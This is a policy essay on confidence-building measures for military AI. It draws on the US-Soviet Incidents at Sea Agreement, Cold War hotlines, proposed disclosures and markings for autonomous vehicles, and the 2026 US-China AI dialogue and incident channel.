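The collision rules determine which ships must give way. If two ships meet head-on, for example, both turn to the right. The rules apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships as well as ferries, tankers and yachts. In the agreement, two navies promised each other to obey rules that already covered them, so it did not extend a civilian norm to armed forces.

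The collision rules never excluded warships, so the two navies could start from a shared rule and add what only warships needed, such as the promise not to stage mock attacks. The UN's texts on civilian AI do exclude military uses, so governments that wanted a similar agreement for AI would first have to decide that the civilian rule applied to their armed forces.

The collision rules also needed little enforcement, because neither captain gains by turning the wrong way when two ships meet head-on. The promise not to harass was harder to keep, since a captain could benefit from frightening a rival away from an exercise. Regular complaints at the annual meetings discouraged such harassment. Naval officers ran the meetings and kept them out of the news, so they could admit mistakes without publicly embarrassing their governments.

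American naval figures suggest that the agreement worked. The US Navy counted more than a hundred dangerous incidents a year in the late 1960s, but only about forty in the year to mid-1983, when relations were again very bad. But these are one side's figures, and Soviet officers had also gained a decade of experience operating far from home. The agreement probably contributed to the decline, though nobody can say how much.

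The agreement's limits became clear in February 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The Soviet Union claimed the waters, and the two governments disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to sail there. Rules for avoiding accidents couldn't settle that dispute, and the agreement applied only to the high seas. Russian aircraft have also flown dangerously close to American warships since the Cold War, although the agreement is still in force.

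### What armed forces could borrow for AI

Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles, along with several smaller measures. Others have since suggested also sharing test results. The table shows which civilian practices these ideas resemble and what armed forces would have to reveal.

| Measure | Similar civilian practice | What armed forces would disclose |
|---|---|---|
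| Notices of tests and deployments | Warnings to pilots and sailors about hazards such as rocket launches | Where and when autonomous vehicles will operate |
| Shared testing standards | Published standards for testing civilian AI | How they test, but not necessarily the results |
| Shared test results | System cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and faults | Some of what a system can do and where it fails |
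| Markings on vehicles | Turquoise lights that show when some cars are driving themselves | Whether a vehicle is acting autonomously |
| An incidents agreement | Collision rules at sea | How vehicles will behave near others, and what went wrong after an accident |

Notices of tests and exercises are the easiest of these measures to adopt because they reveal little about how a weapon works. Governments already announce many missile tests so that nobody mistakes them for an attack. A notice about a drone exercise could prevent the same kind of mistake, though a navy that relied on surprise would not want to send one.

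Testing standards address the separate danger that rival armies will rush to deploy autonomous weapons. If each fears that the other will deploy them first, both may skip tests, and their weapons will be more likely to malfunction. Governments could publish how they test military AI without releasing results for particular weapons. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, promoting their use without sharing the reviews themselves.

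But better testing also helps a rival build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre say governments would have to weigh this against the danger of accidents. For example, a navy should be glad in peacetime if a rival's drone can tell a ferry from a warship, though it might not want the drone to have that ability during a war.

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes exchanging the results of evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It argues that these results show what a model does without revealing how its developers built it. Sharing them could also make an apology more believable. If an army had already disclosed that its software sometimes misread radar signals, a rival would have more reason to accept that a later attack was an accident.

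This is a good argument, but the rival could use the same disclosure to fool the software. Shoker and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI, suggest starting with the countries that endorsed the American declaration on responsible military AI. Those countries are mostly friendly to one another, so they have less to fear from sharing their weaknesses, but they are also less likely to fight each other by mistake.

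Markings are also hard to trust. When a fighter pilot tips a wing to show that the plane is carrying missiles, the other pilot can see them, but a light on a boat can't prove that its software is autonomous. An army might leave the light off to disguise an autonomous boat, or switch it on to keep rivals away. Even a light used in good faith could mislead, because many vehicles switch between modes and their operators sometimes misunderstand which mode is on.

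A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to check because inspectors would need to examine the software. Rules about behaviour avoid much of this difficulty, because outsiders can see how a boat moves without reading its code. For instance, an incidents agreement might forbid autonomous boats to cross closely in front of a warship and require their owner to explain any collision.

Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a rule under which autonomous vehicles fire only if someone fires at them first. If every country followed it, no autonomous vehicle would start a battle. But a rival that trusted the rule could safely surround an autonomous boat, jam its radio or steal it. In December 2016, for example, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. A country that feared this might want its boats to be less predictable.

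### The American and Chinese channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The first exchange on AI took place that month during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two presidents then endorsed both arrangements during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

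ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and gave the date as "in November 2026". The two passages are otherwise nearly identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither defines an incident or mentions armed forces.

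The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting added that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that this echoes the two governments' 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. She also stresses that the new arrangements don't slow either country's work on AI or change which one is ahead, and that they include no way to verify or enforce anything. She therefore considers them confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

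A near-accident may have made the subject more urgent. According to a CNN report summarised in Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship that spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter.

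CNN published the story two days before American and Chinese officials discussed the channel in New York, but neither government has connected the two. The channel probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because American officers believed the report and were unlikely to warn China that they were about to board its ship. A careful human check of the software's output stopped them. But if the soldiers had boarded, a trusted channel might have helped the United States explain that it had made a mistake and was not trying to start a confrontation.

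It is still unclear whether the channel covers such cases. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators hoped to agree in November on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly. Wang reports that they also disagreed about who should decide when an incident is a serious threat to national security. Each government could keep quiet about its own failures if it decided for itself, but giving the other side the power to demand a report would let it use the channel to ask about secret programmes.

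The trade officials who run the dialogue may also be the wrong people to handle a military accident. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads it for the United States. A week before the Shenzhen summit, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would spread a civilian safety norm between rivals, but a US admiral trying to find out why a Chinese drone had opened fire would need to reach a counterpart in the Chinese navy. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

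It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached their loose understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Reuters didn't mention a session of the dialogue in its account of Bessent's interview the next day. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the exchange as due that month. Either government could argue that the presidents' conversation met the deadline.

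Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. An undated article from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. Both proposals would probably be easier to agree on than measures on weapons, because neither requires a government to reveal its own weapons. They would also keep the dialogue on civilian AI. By contrast, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) includes direct talks about military uses as an option.

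### When nobody answers the hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when messages between their leaders had sometimes taken hours to arrive. During the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft taking off near the Soviet fleet were going to help an American ship attacked by Israel. He didn't want Soviet commanders to think their fleet was the target.

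An article in Lawfare suggests that the hotline and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents could be models for AI. The 1971 agreement required each superpower to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It is in some ways a better model than the hotline because it specified what to report. The article also warns that rules for AI can't depend on what today's systems can do, since those rules could be out of date within months.

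China and the United States have had much less success with military communication. They set up regular maritime safety talks in 1998. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. For hours, the American ambassador couldn't get senior officials in Beijing to take his calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

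China had also cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the two governments did not agree to resume them for more than a year. China was therefore withdrawing communication to punish the United States. This is a kind of enforcement linkage, and it makes a hotline least reliable in the crises that governments created it for.

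American and Chinese officials also have a deeper disagreement about safety. American officials want rules that prevent accidents when their ships and aircraft operate near China. Chinese officials would prefer them to stay away, and have compared such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. American captains might keep a greater distance if they feared an accident more, so China has less reason to make encounters safe.

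Routine messages seem to survive bad relations better than calls between leaders. Shoker and colleagues note that Russia continued to notify the United States of missile launches after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia had its own reason to continue, since an unannounced launch might look like the start of a nuclear attack. An AI channel might be more useful if it worked the same way, with duty officers who sent standard notices every week and didn't need a minister's permission to answer a question.

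Even a hotline that someone answers can't prevent every accident. Some autonomous vehicles are useful because they can continue their mission without a radio link. If two leaders agreed to stop fighting, they might be unable to recall a drone already on its way, and could at best warn each other that it was coming.

### Do such measures lead to limits?

Confidence-building measures have come before arms limits in several cases, but not in others.

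| Measure | What followed | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | A ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later | The missile crisis had frightened both governments |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No treaty limiting either navy's warships | Both navies expected to need their ships |
| Notices and inspections of army exercises in Europe, 1986 | Limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft in 1990 | Mikhail Gorbachev was improving relations with the West |
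| Border measures between China, Russia and three Central Asian countries, 1996 | Limits on troops near the borders in 1997 | The countries were settling old border disputes |
| Notices of exercises between India and Pakistan since 1991 | No arms limits; both built more nuclear weapons | Their dispute over Kashmir continued |
| Border rules between China and India, 1996 and 2005 | No comparable limits; a deadly clash in 2020 | They still disagreed about where the border was |

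In the three cases that ended in limits, relations were already improving or a crisis had given both sides a reason to act, which may explain both the early measure and the later treaty. The measures may still have helped. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to let foreign officers inspect exercises on its territory. A year later, when its generals had begun to learn that they could admit inspectors without disaster, it accepted much more intrusive inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

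Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* observes that the superpowers worked on trust while also taking concrete steps to reduce what made each side feel insecure. This fits the record better than the idea that talks alone produce limits. India and China had border rules for decades without resolving their dispute, but Horowitz and Scharre think the rules probably reduced the death toll in the 2020 border clash, because soldiers on both sides generally followed them and avoided using firearms.

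Cooperation between civilians has an even weaker record of leading to military limits. Horowitz and Scharre compare joint research on AI safety with the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The mission was a success for the scientists and engineers. The two governments began talks on anti-satellite weapons three years later but never agreed on a limit.

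Bans can also come before confidence-building measures. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 but didn't agree until 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, as a partial substitute for the inspections the treaty lacked. Many members don't submit these declarations. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions didn't wait for rivals to build trust either. States that want to ban autonomous weapons therefore don't need to finish a confidence-building programme first.

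Some measures could make a ban harder to achieve. Governments that write rules for how autonomous boats should behave are assuming that navies will have them, and a government that had agreed to mark its drones could argue that it had already dealt with the danger. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a broad code of conduct might weaken momentum for further cooperation. As with the declarations on responsible military AI, the risk is greatest with governments that already prefer a milder alternative to a ban.

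Confidence-building measures and bans also protect different people. A hotline or a rule about keeping distance helps two armed forces that want to avoid a war. It does nothing for a soldier or farmer whom a drone selects as a target during one. In 2024 Shoker and colleagues found little sign that autonomous weapons in Ukraine had caused more escalation than remotely piloted drones. If that is right, those weapons killed people there without creating the danger that confidence-building measures are best at reducing.

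An incidents agreement could still produce evidence that campaigners now lack. Navies would need a working definition of autonomy to decide which boats to mark as autonomous, and they would have to establish whether a person or the software had made the decision that led to an accident. After some years of these reports, governments would know more about how often autonomous systems fail and whether anyone could have prevented the failures. They might conclude that some uses are too dangerous to allow, or that better software would be enough.
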